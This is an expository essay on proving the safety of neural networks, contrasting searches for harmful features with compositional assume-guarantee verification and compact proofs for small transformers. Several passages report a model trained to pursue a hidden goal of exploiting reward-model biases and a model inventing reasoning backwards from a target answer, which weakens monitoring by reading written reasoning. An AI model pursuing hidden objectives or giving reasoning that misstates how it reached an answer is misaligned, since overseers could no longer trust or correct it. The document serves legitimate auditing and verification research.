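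A search that finds nothing is some evidence that a model has no harmful mechanism, but how much depends on how likely the search was to miss one. Suppose we start with a 10% chance that the model has a harmful mechanism. If an audit would detect it 25% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to 7.7%. If the audit would detect it 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 0.6%. Lindsey and colleagues think their own method is closer to the first case. They write that failing to find a problem would provide only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because there is a significant chance that they would have missed it.

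### What an incomplete search can establish

The opposite of an absence claim is much easier to prove:

∃d ∈ H, ∃c ∈ C(X): d ∈ c

Disproving the claim that no harmful circuit exists requires only one harmful feature in one circuit, regardless of how many other circuits produce the same behaviour or how much of the model remains unexplained. Joshi and colleagues caution that removing a circuit may not locate a behaviour uniquely, but showing that the circuit has an effect is enough to disprove the claim.

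Lindsey and colleagues found such a case in a model that had learned a hidden goal. Its developers had trained it to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The supposed biases included preferences for following a poem with a rhyme about it and for telling people to vote. Features for these biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when no bias was relevant. The researchers inhibited the features by pushing their activations below zero and measured how often the odd behaviours occurred.

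| Behaviour | Normally | With the features inhibited |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| Telling the user to call 911 | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the user to vote | 56% | 0% |

The last two rows come from samples of only 50 answers, but the differences are large enough to show that these features influence the behaviour, which is what an auditor looking for a hidden goal needs to know.

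The same model also shows how much a successful audit can leave out. Its developers had trained it to put chocolate in recipes, and when a user asked for the best ingredient in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed only weakly to this answer. Features that are active in recipes unrelated to chocolate, such as features for herbs, contributed more. Inhibiting the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", but this pushed them below zero, which is a stronger intervention than removing them. This is a problem for E5, which assumes that a harmful feature takes part whenever the model behaves harmfully. Here one did, but most of the behaviour's support came from features that nobody would have put in H.

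In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a model with this kind of hidden goal for an auditing exercise. Four teams investigated it without knowing the goal. Three of them had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, so the result doesn't show that features alone would have been enough. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and failed to find the goal, so to them it would have looked much like a model without one.

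A single finding can also refute someone else's claim that a model is safe. Suppose a developer argues that people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Haiku started from a target answer and worked backwards to invent an intermediate result that would lead to it. This case disproves the claim that the written reasoning always reflects how the model got its answer. It doesn't show how often this happens, so the claim could still be true of most answers.

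Comparing a model before and after training is similarly useful because it narrows the search to what has changed, and finding one worrying change is informative even if others remain undiscovered. Lindsey and colleagues infer that Haiku's features for harmful requests formed during fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. These features combine information from older features for particular kinds of harmful content. The researchers also think fine-tuning created the link between the assistant and the bias features in the hidden-goal model, and they suggest that auditors look for other features and circuits tied to the assistant in this way. However, concluding that training introduced nothing harmful would be another absence claim, and a new mechanism could be in the part of the model that the dictionary misses.

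### A bound on all routes together

A defender of the enumerative plan could reply that it would be enough to prove that all the harmful features together have too little influence to matter, whichever routes they use. This single bound would cover every circuit in C(X), so nobody would need to list the circuits or test the backups and the 200 small routes separately.

A simple case shows what the proof would involve. Suppose a model deceives the user only if something raises a certain score by at least 1. The score is w · h, where h is the final activation vector and w is a fixed direction. The vector h is a sum of feature contributions xᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is a feature's direction and xᵢ is its activation, plus an unexplained remainder e. The harmful features and the remainder can then raise the score by at most

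Σ Xᵢ |w · dᵢ| + E ‖w‖

The sum covers every feature in H. Xᵢ is the highest activation feature i can reach on any input, and E is the greatest length the remainder can have on any input. If H has 200 features, each with Xᵢ = 2 and |w · dᵢ| = 0.001, together they can add at most 0.4, which is below 1. This bound holds even if no one has traced any circuits.

The remainder can still make the proof fail. If w has length 1 and E is 3, the bound is 3.4, which is too high. With this w, the proof works only if E is below 0.6 on every possible input. The averages that researchers report for transcoders don't limit the worst case, and the disguised malware request suggests that the worst case may be far above the average.

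Depth makes the proof harder. The formula covers only what the features write directly into the final vector, but a feature in an early layer also affects what later layers compute. If we know only that each layer can at most double a change, a change could be 262,144 times as large after 18 layers. The true growth may be much smaller, but we would have to prove that for all inputs. Researchers have used mechanistic explanations to prove bounds only for small models.

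Even a tight bound would depend on the right H. In the max(a, b) example, suppose H contains a but omits b because someone labelled it harmless. Removing everything in H then leaves the output unchanged, so a tight bound on the effect of removal would be zero, even though the harmful signal still reaches the output. Similarly, a perfect bound on the bias features in the hidden-goal model would have left out the herb features that helped to produce "Chocolate".

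## Verifying a whole from verified parts

An absence claim must cover every circuit that could produce a harmful output. The verification plan is instead to prove that the network's parts together always produce an acceptable output, whichever circuits are responsible. Computer scientists worked out the logic of such proofs long before anyone applied it to neural networks, so we can check whether it requires the parts to form a strict hierarchy.

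### Combining two guarantees

The simplest rule of assume-guarantee reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

- M₁ guarantees A.
- M₂ guarantees P whenever A holds.
- Therefore M₁ and M₂ together guarantee P.

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, illustrate this kind of reasoning with a car's emergency braking system. M₁ is a neural network that classifies camera images of traffic lights, and M₂ is the braking system and the vehicle. P is the property that the car stops within three seconds whenever the light ahead is red, and A is the statement that the network outputs "red" whenever the light is red. One person can prove A about the network alone, while another proves that the car stops within three seconds of a "red" output. Nobody has to analyse the network and the car together, and the proof about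 the car deals with a few labels instead of every possible camera image.

*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that, for communicating programs, the rule is sound (true premises never lead to a false conclusion) and complete (a suitable A exists whenever the whole system has property P). In the worst case, A is a full description of M₁, and the proof about M₂ becomes a proof about the entire system. The rule therefore still applies when the two parts are entangled, but the entanglement can make A so complicated that splitting the system saves no work.

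### Exact interfaces and true specifications

The rule requires A to mean the same thing in both premises. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that specifications are not enough if the interfaces between parts don't preserve the meanings those specifications depend on. In the braking example, the network's designers might use "red" only for round red lights, while the braking system's designers assume it includes red arrows. Both proofs could then be correct without either one covering a red arrow.

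Converting numbers can cause the same problem. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) verify a model of a car steered by a neural network. Before a sensor reading reaches the network, software adds 4 to it and divides by 8, so a reading of 3.25 arrives as about 0.91. Their specification includes this conversion. Without it, the proof about the network and the proof about the car could both be correct but refer to different quantities.

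If the parts are circuits, the interface between them is the activations that one circuit reads from another. A label such as "begins with S" is not enough to specify them, because a later circuit may depend on how strongly the feature is active and for which words. Feature absorption can also give the label hidden exceptions, so a proof that relied on the label could reach a false conclusion even if every later step were correct.

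### When each part relies on the other

Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) point out in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* that the plain rule treats two parts as if they formed a pipeline, even if the parts send messages back and forth. It is often more natural to let each part's specification assume that the other part behaves well, but this can make the argument circular.

Suppose one part outputs x, another outputs y, and each copies the other's current output. The first part keeps x at or below 1 as long as y is at or below 1, and the second keeps y at or below 1 as long as x is. These two guarantees don't show that either output stays at or below 1, because x = y = 5 is also consistent with each part copying the other.

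A time delay fixes this. Let each part copy what the other output one step earlier, and let both start at 0:

x(t) = y(t − 1)

y(t) = x(t − 1)

x(0) = y(0) = 0

Both outputs are at most 1 at the start. If both have been at most 1 up to step t − 1, they are at most 1 at step t. By induction, they never exceed 1. The starting values are essential, because two parts that started at 5 would stay at 5.

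Misra and Chandy used induction over time to justify circular rules in 1981, as *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) notes. McMillan's version, in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (1999), requires a proof that if Q holds up to step t − 1, then P holds up to step t. Abadi and Lamport, in *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), explain that the ordinary statement "if the surroundings meet the assumption, the part meets its guarantee" is true even of a part that breaks its guarantee at step 3, provided its surroundings break the assumption at step 4. The statement could therefore be true of two parts that both break their guarantees. To prevent this, Abadi and Lamport require each guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than its assumption, so there can be no first step at which a guarantee fails.

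Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, used a theorem prover to check that McMillan's rule is sound. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) found that several circular rules are incomplete, meaning they cannot prove some true properties. It also introduced a complete circular rule and showed how to convert efficiently between proofs that use its circular rules and non-circular proofs.

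Daggitt and colleagues' car example shows how this works with a neural network. The wind can shift by at most 1 unit per time step, and the sensor's reading of the car's position is off by at most 0.25. The network's specification applies when the current reading s(t) and the previous reading s(t − 1) are both between −3.25 and 3.25. The network's output, which is the change in the car's sideways velocity, must then differ from −2s(t) + s(t − 1) by less than 1.25.

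In their model, the position changes at each step by the velocity plus the wind. If we substitute the network's specification into those equations, the earlier positions cancel and leave

next position = wind shift + steering error − 2 × current sensor error + previous sensor error

The next position is therefore less than 1 + 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3 units from the centre of the road, and the next reading is less than 3.25 units from it, as the network's specification assumes. The network depends on the car staying near the centre, and the car depends on the network to stay there. If the car starts at rest in the centre and in still air, induction shows that it stays within 3 units of the centre forever.

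The same argument works inside a transformer, with layers in place of time steps, because every influence in a forward pass runs from a lower layer to a higher one. Two circuits that read from each other can each assume that the other has met its specification in all earlier layers. When the model generates text, the induction runs over token positions as well as layers. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* uses time in its proofs for a similar reason, since time provides an order and nobody has to choose a fixed one for the components. Compositional verification therefore does not need features to always rank below circuits.

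### Why the realiser can vary

It doesn't need fixed parts either. Daggitt and colleagues divide the proof about a system with a neural network into two statements:

ψ(N)

∀f: ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))

N is the network, S is the ordinary software around it, and W is a model of the physical world. ψ is the network's specification, and Φ is the safety property of the whole system. The second statement covers every function f that meets ψ, so it does not depend on how the network computes its outputs. A developer who retrains the network has to prove the first statement again but can keep the second.

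The same holds for a part inside a network. If either of two parts can fill a role and both meet its specification, the rest of the proof stays the same whichever one the network uses. A feature can also have several roles, as long as its specification covers them all. In the earlier example, feature 2 signals a window to one circuit and a chimney to another. Its specification could state how strongly it responds to dark rectangles, and each circuit's specification could describe what the circuit does with that response.

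Redundancy makes absence claims harder to prove, but it can make this kind of proof easier. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) verifies an emergency braking system that takes the median of three distance estimates. In suitable conditions, the radar and laser estimates are accurate to within a known margin, but the third, from a machine-learning camera system, has no guarantee. If two of the three estimates are within the margin, the median of all three must be too, so in those conditions the proof needs no information about the camera.

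A single circuit can also support a guarantee about the network's output. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search for such circuits in vision networks. They hold everything outside a circuit at constant values and prove that its output differs from the full network's by at most δ throughout a continuous region of inputs. Adding δ to any upper limit proved for the circuit's output in that region therefore gives an upper limit for the network's output. This would remain true even if another circuit met the same bound. However, the regions surround chosen inputs, so a safety claim about every input would need regions that together cover all inputs.

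### Systems with neural networks as parts

Most applications of compositional verification to neural networks treat the network as a single part of a larger machine. A 2018 paper by Păsăreanu and colleagues examines a collision-avoidance system for drones, which uses small networks to recommend turns. The researchers grouped about 2.7 million inputs with known correct answers into regions and used a solver to check whether the network gave the right answer throughout each region. The solver proved this for 125 regions and ruled out particular wrong answers for another 52. These guarantees hold only within the proven regions, so the rest of the system needs a monitor that detects inputs outside them and switches to a safe action.

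Researchers can also work in the other direction and calculate what the rest of the system needs from the network. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it. From models of the controller and the aircraft's motion, they computed the weakest assumption, which is the least demanding condition on the network's outputs that keeps the aircraft safe. The conditions turned out to be simple:

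| Model of controller and aircraft | Weakest assumption | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|
| 99 states | 7 states | 0.08 seconds |
| 8,919 states | 91 states | 0.4 seconds |
| 92,709 states | 301 states | 82 seconds |

They judged it infeasible to prove that the network and camera meet this condition, so they proposed checking it while the aircraft is moving. For both versions of the network they analysed, the probability of a violation approached 1 as the run got longer. Their argument from the parts to the whole was complete, but it relied on a condition they had not proved for the network and camera.

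Some researchers accept a probability in place of a proof. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that TaxiNet estimated the aircraft's heading correctly on 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They then calculated the highest probability that the aircraft would leave the safe area over two successive 20-step stretches, given at least a 90% chance that it started on the centre line and pointed along it. This was 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark. When they pooled the bright and dark images, it was 30.7%, which greatly understates the danger in the dark. A probabilistic guarantee applies only to inputs like those used to estimate it, so it does not hold against attackers, who choose other kinds of input.

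Full proofs exist for smaller networks. Daggitt and colleagues also verified a network that chooses drug doses from five measurements, such as the patient's age and weight. It has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. A solver proved that each dose keeps the drug's peak concentration below a limit, and a separate proof of about 1,200 lines extended this to any number of doses. The theorem prover cannot yet check the solver's result, so the combined proof assumes that result is correct.

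In all of these systems, engineers designed the interface around the network. TaxiNet's engineers, for example, chose to have it output a distance and an angle, and they knew what both meant. Nobody designed the interfaces between circuits inside a language model, so researchers would have to discover them. Daggitt and colleagues avoid this task and describe the network as having no "semantically meaningful decomposition". Interpretability researchers may disagree, but they still have to find a decomposition whose parts have provable specifications.

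### How errors grow through layers

Descriptions of trained networks are usually approximate. Suppose a researcher divides a network into successive blocks and describes each with a simple formula. A block's error ε is the largest difference between its output and the formula's on the same input. Its sensitivity L is the most by which it can magnify a difference between two inputs. After n blocks, the difference between the network and its description is at most

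ε₁L₂L₃…Lₙ + ε₂L₃…Lₙ + … + εₙ

Each block's error passes through all the later blocks, and each of them may magnify it. If every block has an error of 0.01 and a sensitivity of 2, the total error after three blocks is at most 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.07. The table shows this bound for other sensitivities and depths.

| Sensitivity of each block | 3 blocks | 10 blocks | 30 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
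| 1 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1.1 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 10.23 | 10,737,418 |

A real network may do much better than this, but we can't prove it from the errors and sensitivities alone. If every block doubles its input and every formula doubles its input and adds 0.01, the total error is exactly the number in the last row.

This difficulty comes from depth and worst-case reasoning. A network whose features composed strictly into circuits would have the same bound if its errors and sensitivities were the same, because the formula contains nothing else. Strict composition could help indirectly if it allowed more accurate descriptions, but halving every error would only halve the bound. With a sensitivity of 2, the bound for thirty blocks would still be more than five million.

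The residual stream makes a low bound hard to obtain. Each layer adds its output to a copy of its input, so an incoming error passes through in full and the added output may increase it. If the added output has a sensitivity of only 0.1, the whole layer's sensitivity can be as high as 1.1. The added output may also plausibly cancel part of the error, since Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers often partly oppose each other. Using this cancellation in a proof would require treating the two layers as one block and showing that it happens on every input.

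Errors need not accumulate if some blocks correct them. The steering network does this, since its specification requires the car to return to the same range at every step despite small earlier errors. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on a drug delivery system, contrasts proofs based on this kind of specification with tools that calculate a system's possible states step by step, where approximation errors compound and limit the guarantee to a finite period. Inside a network, a block that rounded every activation to 0 or 1 would remove any incoming error below 0.5. A ReLU corrects less, by setting small negative readings to zero. If researchers could find blocks that reliably correct errors in their inputs, these would be good places to divide a network.

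The bound on the total error also grows with the number of parts when we measure how often a description is wrong instead of how wrong it is. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) show that a description can be accurate for each component but not for the whole, because errors may compound. If each component's description fails on at most 1% of inputs, the descriptions of three components fail on at most 3% between them. For 100 components the bound is 100%, which gives no information. Palumbo and colleagues therefore test increasingly long sequences of components as well as individual ones. This gives a more accurate estimate for typical inputs, but it loses the reduction in work that compositional reasoning was supposed to provide.

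### Interference between overlapping features

Interference between features in superposition is another source of error. Suppose 1,000 other features are active at strength 1, and each has an overlap of 0.03 with the feature we want to read. If the overlaps all have the same sign, the interference has size 1,000 × 0.03 = 30, even when the feature we want to read is inactive. If the signs are random and independent, the overlaps mostly cancel, and the typical size is 0.03 × √1,000, or about 0.95.

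| Other active features | Worst case | Typical size with random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.95 |

With 100 active features, interference is usually small enough for a network to distinguish an inactive feature from one with strength 1. If the signs of the 100 contributions were random, the chance that all were positive would be about 1 in 10³⁰, and ordinary testing would never encounter that case. But features don't activate together at random, and an attacker could look for a prompt that activates many features whose contributions add up. A proof has to use the worst case unless someone shows that no input can produce it.

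The features overlap because each one is realised by many neurons and each neuron helps realise many features. This is separate from how features relate to circuits, so a network could have overlapping features that still composed strictly into circuits. The gap between 0.3 and 3 comes from worst-case reasoning. Proving that at most 20 of the features with positive overlap can be active together would reduce the bound from 3 to 0.6, without changing any feature's role or removing any overlap.

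Many-to-many realisation between features and circuits makes specifications harder to write. Suppose a network has 20 roles with two possible realisers each, and it switches between them depending on the input. If both realisers of each role meet a common specification, 40 proofs about individual realisers are enough. If they behave so differently that no useful common specification exists, a proof might have to consider all 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million. Assume-guarantee reasoning allows either proof, so the amount of work depends on whether researchers can find specifications loose enough for both realisers to meet but strict enough to imply the safety property.

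## Proofs about trained networks that use mechanistic explanations

Assume-guarantee reasoning permits proofs about networks whose parts overlap, but that doesn't mean anyone can find such proofs for trained networks. A few groups have tried, using networks small enough to explain almost completely. The groups chose different kinds of parts, so their results give some idea of how neatly a network must divide for a proof to be practical.

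### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. Each has one attention head, no MLP, 32-dimensional vectors and about 8,000 weights. They trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, and the models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. They also tried the method on 604 models that read lists of other lengths.

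There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy. This requires no understanding of the model, but every extra number in the list makes the proof 64 times longer. There are about 10³⁶ possible lists of 20 numbers.

To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues divided the model into three parts. The QK circuit determines how much attention each number gets, the OV circuit determines what the head writes when it attends to a number, and the direct path carries the last number straight to the output. They found that the head attends more to larger numbers, with each increase of 1 multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and copies the numbers it attends to. Full attention to a number raises its logit about 21.7 above the average of the others. The direct path has little effect.

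The table gives a rough estimate, based on these averages, of how far the logit for 10 exceeds the logit for 9 when 10 is the largest number. The estimate ignores everything the explanation leaves out.

| Input | Attention to 10 | Attention to 9s | Lead of 10 over 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 1, 1 | 77% | 23% | 11.9 |
| 10, 9, 9, 1 | 63% | 37% | 5.7 |
| 10, 9, 9, 9 | 53% | 47% | 1.5 |

If someone proves that everything left out can reduce this lead by at most 5, then the model must rank 10 above 9 on the inputs with one or two 9s. The input with three 9s has to count as a mistake, even if the model gets it right. The share of inputs that the model provably gets right is a lower bound on its accuracy.

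The proof must also avoid checking every input individually. Gross and colleagues showed that for this kind of transformer, it is enough to check lists containing at most three different numbers. For example, the model must be right on the input 4, 10, 7, 2 if it is right on every list that ends in 2, has 10 as its largest number and otherwise contains only 4s or only 7s (10s and 2s may repeat). The number of cases then scales as 64³ instead of 64⁴, and the exponent stays at 3 for longer lists.

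Each finished proof consists of a program that computes a number from a model's weights and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. If the explanation is wrong about a particular model, the number will be low, but it will still be a valid lower bound on accuracy.

The division into three parts follows from the architecture and is exact for any weights. The proofs don't use a list of features or assume that each feature has one role.

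### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 models. The table gives the average results for four of them.

| Strategy | Approximate operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
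| Also use a cheaper bound on errors in attention | 2 million | 31.6% |

The explanation makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Beyond that point, making the proof slightly shorter weakens the guarantee a lot. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for models that fitted the simplified account of attention more closely. *Compact Proofs* therefore also offers a way to grade explanations. A more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound, and a simpler one should give a shorter proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for any explanation of a model's causal mechanism.

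The errors in attention show why the guarantee deteriorates. The model's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Each is close to a much simpler matrix, and their product is also close to a simpler one. But when Gross and colleagues bounded the error in each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy guarantee became trivial. They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices out, but that gives up some of the saving. So error bounds that grow from part to part, which can ruin a proof about a deep network, already cause trouble inside one attention head. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why small, unstructured errors don't build up.

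### Modular addition and permutations

The largest-number models have no MLP. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach to one-layer transformers with 512 MLP neurons, trained to add numbers modulo 59. Earlier explanations of such models described the MLP's inputs and outputs but treated the computation between them as a black box.

Yip and colleagues found that the MLP's neurons together approximate an integral. Most neurons respond mainly to one frequency. Among neurons that share a frequency, each contributes the area of one rectangle under a curve, and the rectangles add up to roughly the area the model needs. Since the curve's slope never exceeds 2, each rectangle's position and width are enough to bound how far the curve departs from the rectangle's top. This bounds the MLP's error for all 3,481 pairs of inputs without running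 the model on any of them.

For the four frequencies in Yip and colleagues' main model, the proved limit on the error was between 48% and 70% of the average size of the quantity the neurons compute. The actual error was between 3% and 5%. One reason for the gap is that rectangles that are too large partly cancel rectangles that are too small, and the researchers had no efficient way to account for this. The result is also a guarantee about only one part of the model (V3 in the verification plan) and does not establish how often the whole model gives the right answer.

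In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proved bounds on accuracy. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two permutations (rearrangements) of five objects. The 120 permutations give 14,400 possible inputs. In their explanation, the neurons form independent groups, and each group represents the permutations as movements of a symmetrical set of points.

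Their proof uses the explanation to build an idealised copy of the network. The copy is so symmetrical that the correct answer leads by the same margin on every input, so one run is enough to find that margin. The proof then bounds how far the real network's outputs can differ from the copy's. On any input where the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also be right.

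All 100 networks were right on essentially every input, but the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45 of them and guaranteed nothing for about half. Many of the networks with no guarantee differed from the explanation. In some, for example, a group lacked neurons that it should have according to the explanation. When Wu and colleagues excluded the networks with known differences, the guaranteed accuracy averaged 91.7% across the remaining 55.

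Wu and colleagues also tried to build a proof from an older explanation of the same networks, based on sets of permutations that a neuron responds to in the same way. That explanation correctly describes individual neurons but doesn't explain how they work together. The attempt produced no useful guarantee for any of the networks. They don't conclude that the explanation is false, since a cleverer proof might have used it to get a better guarantee.

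### Testing an explanation part by part

Palumbo and colleagues set a standard for explanations that takes composition into account more directly. They treat the network as a chain of parts t₁, t₂, …, tₙ and the explanation as a matching chain h₁, h₂, …, hₙ. A translation αᵢ turns the network's activations after part i into the terms used by the explanation, such as a list of true and false values. Another translation, γᵢ, turns those terms back into activations. They then require four conditions, or axioms, to hold for every part on all but a small fraction ε of inputs:

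| | Testing part i by itself | Testing all parts up to i together |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing internal states | Given the network's state before part i, hᵢ predicts its state afterwards | Given only the input, h₁ to hᵢ predict the state after part i |
| Comparing final outputs | Using hᵢ in place of tᵢ leaves the output unchanged | Using h₁ to hᵢ in place of t₁ to tᵢ leaves the output unchanged |

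If s is the network's state before part i, the condition in the upper left is

P[αᵢ(tᵢ(s)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(s))] ≥ 1 − ε

and the one in the upper right, for an input x, is

P[αᵢ(tᵢ(…t₁(x))) = hᵢ(…h₁(α₀(x)))] ≥ 1 − ε

In the upper-left condition, each part of the explanation starts from the network's true state. In the upper-right condition, each part starts from the output of the earlier parts, so errors can build up.

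Palumbo and colleagues tested these conditions on a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT logic puzzles. Each puzzle has ten clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₃", and the task is to decide whether five variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. The model was right on 99.76% of test puzzles. Its first layer collects the two halves of each clause. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to puzzles that can be solved by particular settings of the variables, and strong activity in any one of these neurons makes the model answer that the puzzle has a solution.

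They described these neurons in two ways. The simple description lists the choices that activate each neuron. The more complex one uses decision trees, which can also express that some choices make a neuron less active. The table gives upper limits on the failure rates, with 95% confidence.

| Test | Simple description | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which of the 34 neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
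| Getting the same final output | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple description is worse at predicting the model's internal activity but better at reproducing its answers, which is possible because different patterns of activity can lead to the same answer. Someone who checked only the output would choose the description that is less accurate about the neurons. To get the low failure rates in the last row, Palumbo and colleagues also had to set the active neurons to an artificially high value. Without this, the failure rates were 13.5% and 24.9%.

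These are statistical results, not proofs. The account of the first layer matched the model on all 80,000 test puzzles when the order of the two halves of a clause was ignored, but the failure rate could still be about 1 in 27,000. The axioms require parts whose descriptions work together, but they don't require the parts to be features. The analyst chooses how to divide the network, and the explanation is valid only for that division.

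### Circuits with guarantees over a region

Hadad and colleagues prove stronger guarantees for circuits in vision networks. Their guarantees cover every input that can be made by changing each pixel of a sampled image by up to a small amount. To prove that a circuit stays within the chosen tolerance of the full network, they combine the two into one network with a shared input, then run a verification tool on it.

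Circuits that researchers find by testing sample images often lack this property. In networks that recognise handwritten digits, only 19.2% of such circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. All the circuits that Hadad and colleagues found with the verification tool did, and they averaged about 16 neurons, compared with 13 for those found by testing samples. Finding each one took about ten minutes instead of less than a second. In networks that classify small colour photographs, it took about 50 minutes.

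Hadad and colleagues' method can also prove that a circuit keeps working when the activations outside it vary. The proof covers every set of values that the rest of the network could produce for inputs in a given region, whereas ordinary ablation fixes those activations at one value.

Their vision networks are standard benchmarks for verification tools, and they acknowledge that these tools are still limited for state-of-the-art models. The tool also has to analyse the whole network to prove anything about the circuit. The circuit is therefore a result of the proof and does not shorten it, whereas Gross and colleagues used their explanation to avoid most of the work of proving.

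### Why one successful division is enough

Gross and colleagues' 102 strategies gave very different guarantees for the same model, some of them close to zero. The poor ones don't weaken the good ones. If one valid proof shows that a model is at least 95% accurate, then it is, even if every other way of dividing the model leads nowhere. In logical terms, the verification plan needs only one division D that works:

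If there is a division D from which P can be proved, then P is true.

A list of harmless features has no such protection. Suppose two neurons in one part of a network, p and q, are both active when a conversation is about money. In rare cases p's activation rises and q's falls, and a later circuit responds to the difference p − q by making the network mislead the user.

| Way of listing the features | Entries | Harmful entry? |
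|---|---|---|
| By neuron | p: "money", q: "money" | None found |
| By direction | p + q: "money", p − q: "mislead the user" | Yes |

Both lists describe the same activations completely. Someone who checks only the list of neurons could wrongly conclude that no feature is harmful, because the harmful feature appears only in the list of directions. Anyone who uses such a list to argue that a network has no harmful features must show that the claim holds however the network is divided, or show why the other divisions don't matter.

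Suppose the model misleads the user only when p − q is more than 1, and someone proves that p − q never exceeds 0.5. The proof may treat p and q as separate neurons, without referring to misleading at all. It still holds if the features are listed by direction instead, because changing the description doesn't change the behaviour that the proof rules out.

The difference comes from what someone has proved, not from the use of lists. The enumerative plan could also rely on a single list if someone proved the premise it lacks, which is that the model never behaves harmfully unless one of the listed harmful features takes part. This would be a proof about the model's behaviour on all inputs, which is what the verification plan is meant to supply.

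Some claims about circuits similarly take much more checking than others. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how few attention heads are enough to carry the answer in the task with two names. One working set of three heads is enough to show that three suffice in GPT-2 Small, but showing that no smaller set suffices requires ruling out all 144 single heads and all 10,296 pairs. They also certified claims about circuits in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, but these certificates are statistical and allow a small, fixed probability of error.

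Hadad and colleagues identify an exception. If adding parts to a working circuit never stops it from working, one check can cover every circuit without listing them. For example, if the network fails without parts A and B, every working circuit must include A or B. They prove that some combinations of their guarantees meet this condition, although it doesn't hold in general. In one of their examples, a part that outputs x₂ is a working circuit by itself, but adding a part that outputs x₁ makes the result wrong because the network combines its parts with XOR.

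Even when the condition holds, it is more useful for showing that a part is necessary than for showing that it is irrelevant. E4 requires harmful features to be absent from all the relevant circuits, but a part can be unnecessary and still belong to a circuit that works, as in the max(a, b) example.

### Do proofs need networks that divide neatly?

One could object that even one workable division may exist only in networks that happen to be tidy. The experiments with permutations support this objection. All 100 networks had the same architecture and training task and performed almost perfectly, but the proofs gave no guarantee for about half of them. The successful proofs used something close to strict composition, with neurons in independent groups that each do one job.

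But any true claim about a finite set of inputs can be proved by running the network on all of them, so the objection is really that only tidy networks have *short* proofs. A guarantee of zero shows only that one explanation failed. Wu and colleagues suspect that some of the difficult networks approximate an integral, as the modular addition models do. If so, a different explanation might work for them.

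A short proof also doesn't need the network to be tidy in every way. The largest-number proofs rely on a division that the architecture provides. In the modular addition models, about 84% of neurons have more than one role, because they carry a second frequency that helps the model on inputs where the first gives a weak signal. Yip and colleagues could still prove a bound on how the model processes the first frequency, but the bound is loose and doesn't cover what the second frequency does.

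In episode 40 of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2025), Gross explains why proofs are harder when parts of a network have multiple roles. Some of the noise in a network does nothing useful, and he was advising projects that fine-tune networks to remove it. Other noise comes from circuits that are important elsewhere in the model. Removing it would damage the model, so the proof has to show that the noise does little harm to the behavior being studied. If a million directions are almost at right angles, the obvious way to prove it is to compare all 500 billion pairs. Gross suggests arranging the directions systematically, so that a shorter proof can bound their overlaps.

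This supports a weaker form of the objection, in which untidiness lengthens a proof or loosens its bound but doesn't make the proof impossible. It also suggests that developers might make networks easier to verify instead of hoping that training produces tidy ones.

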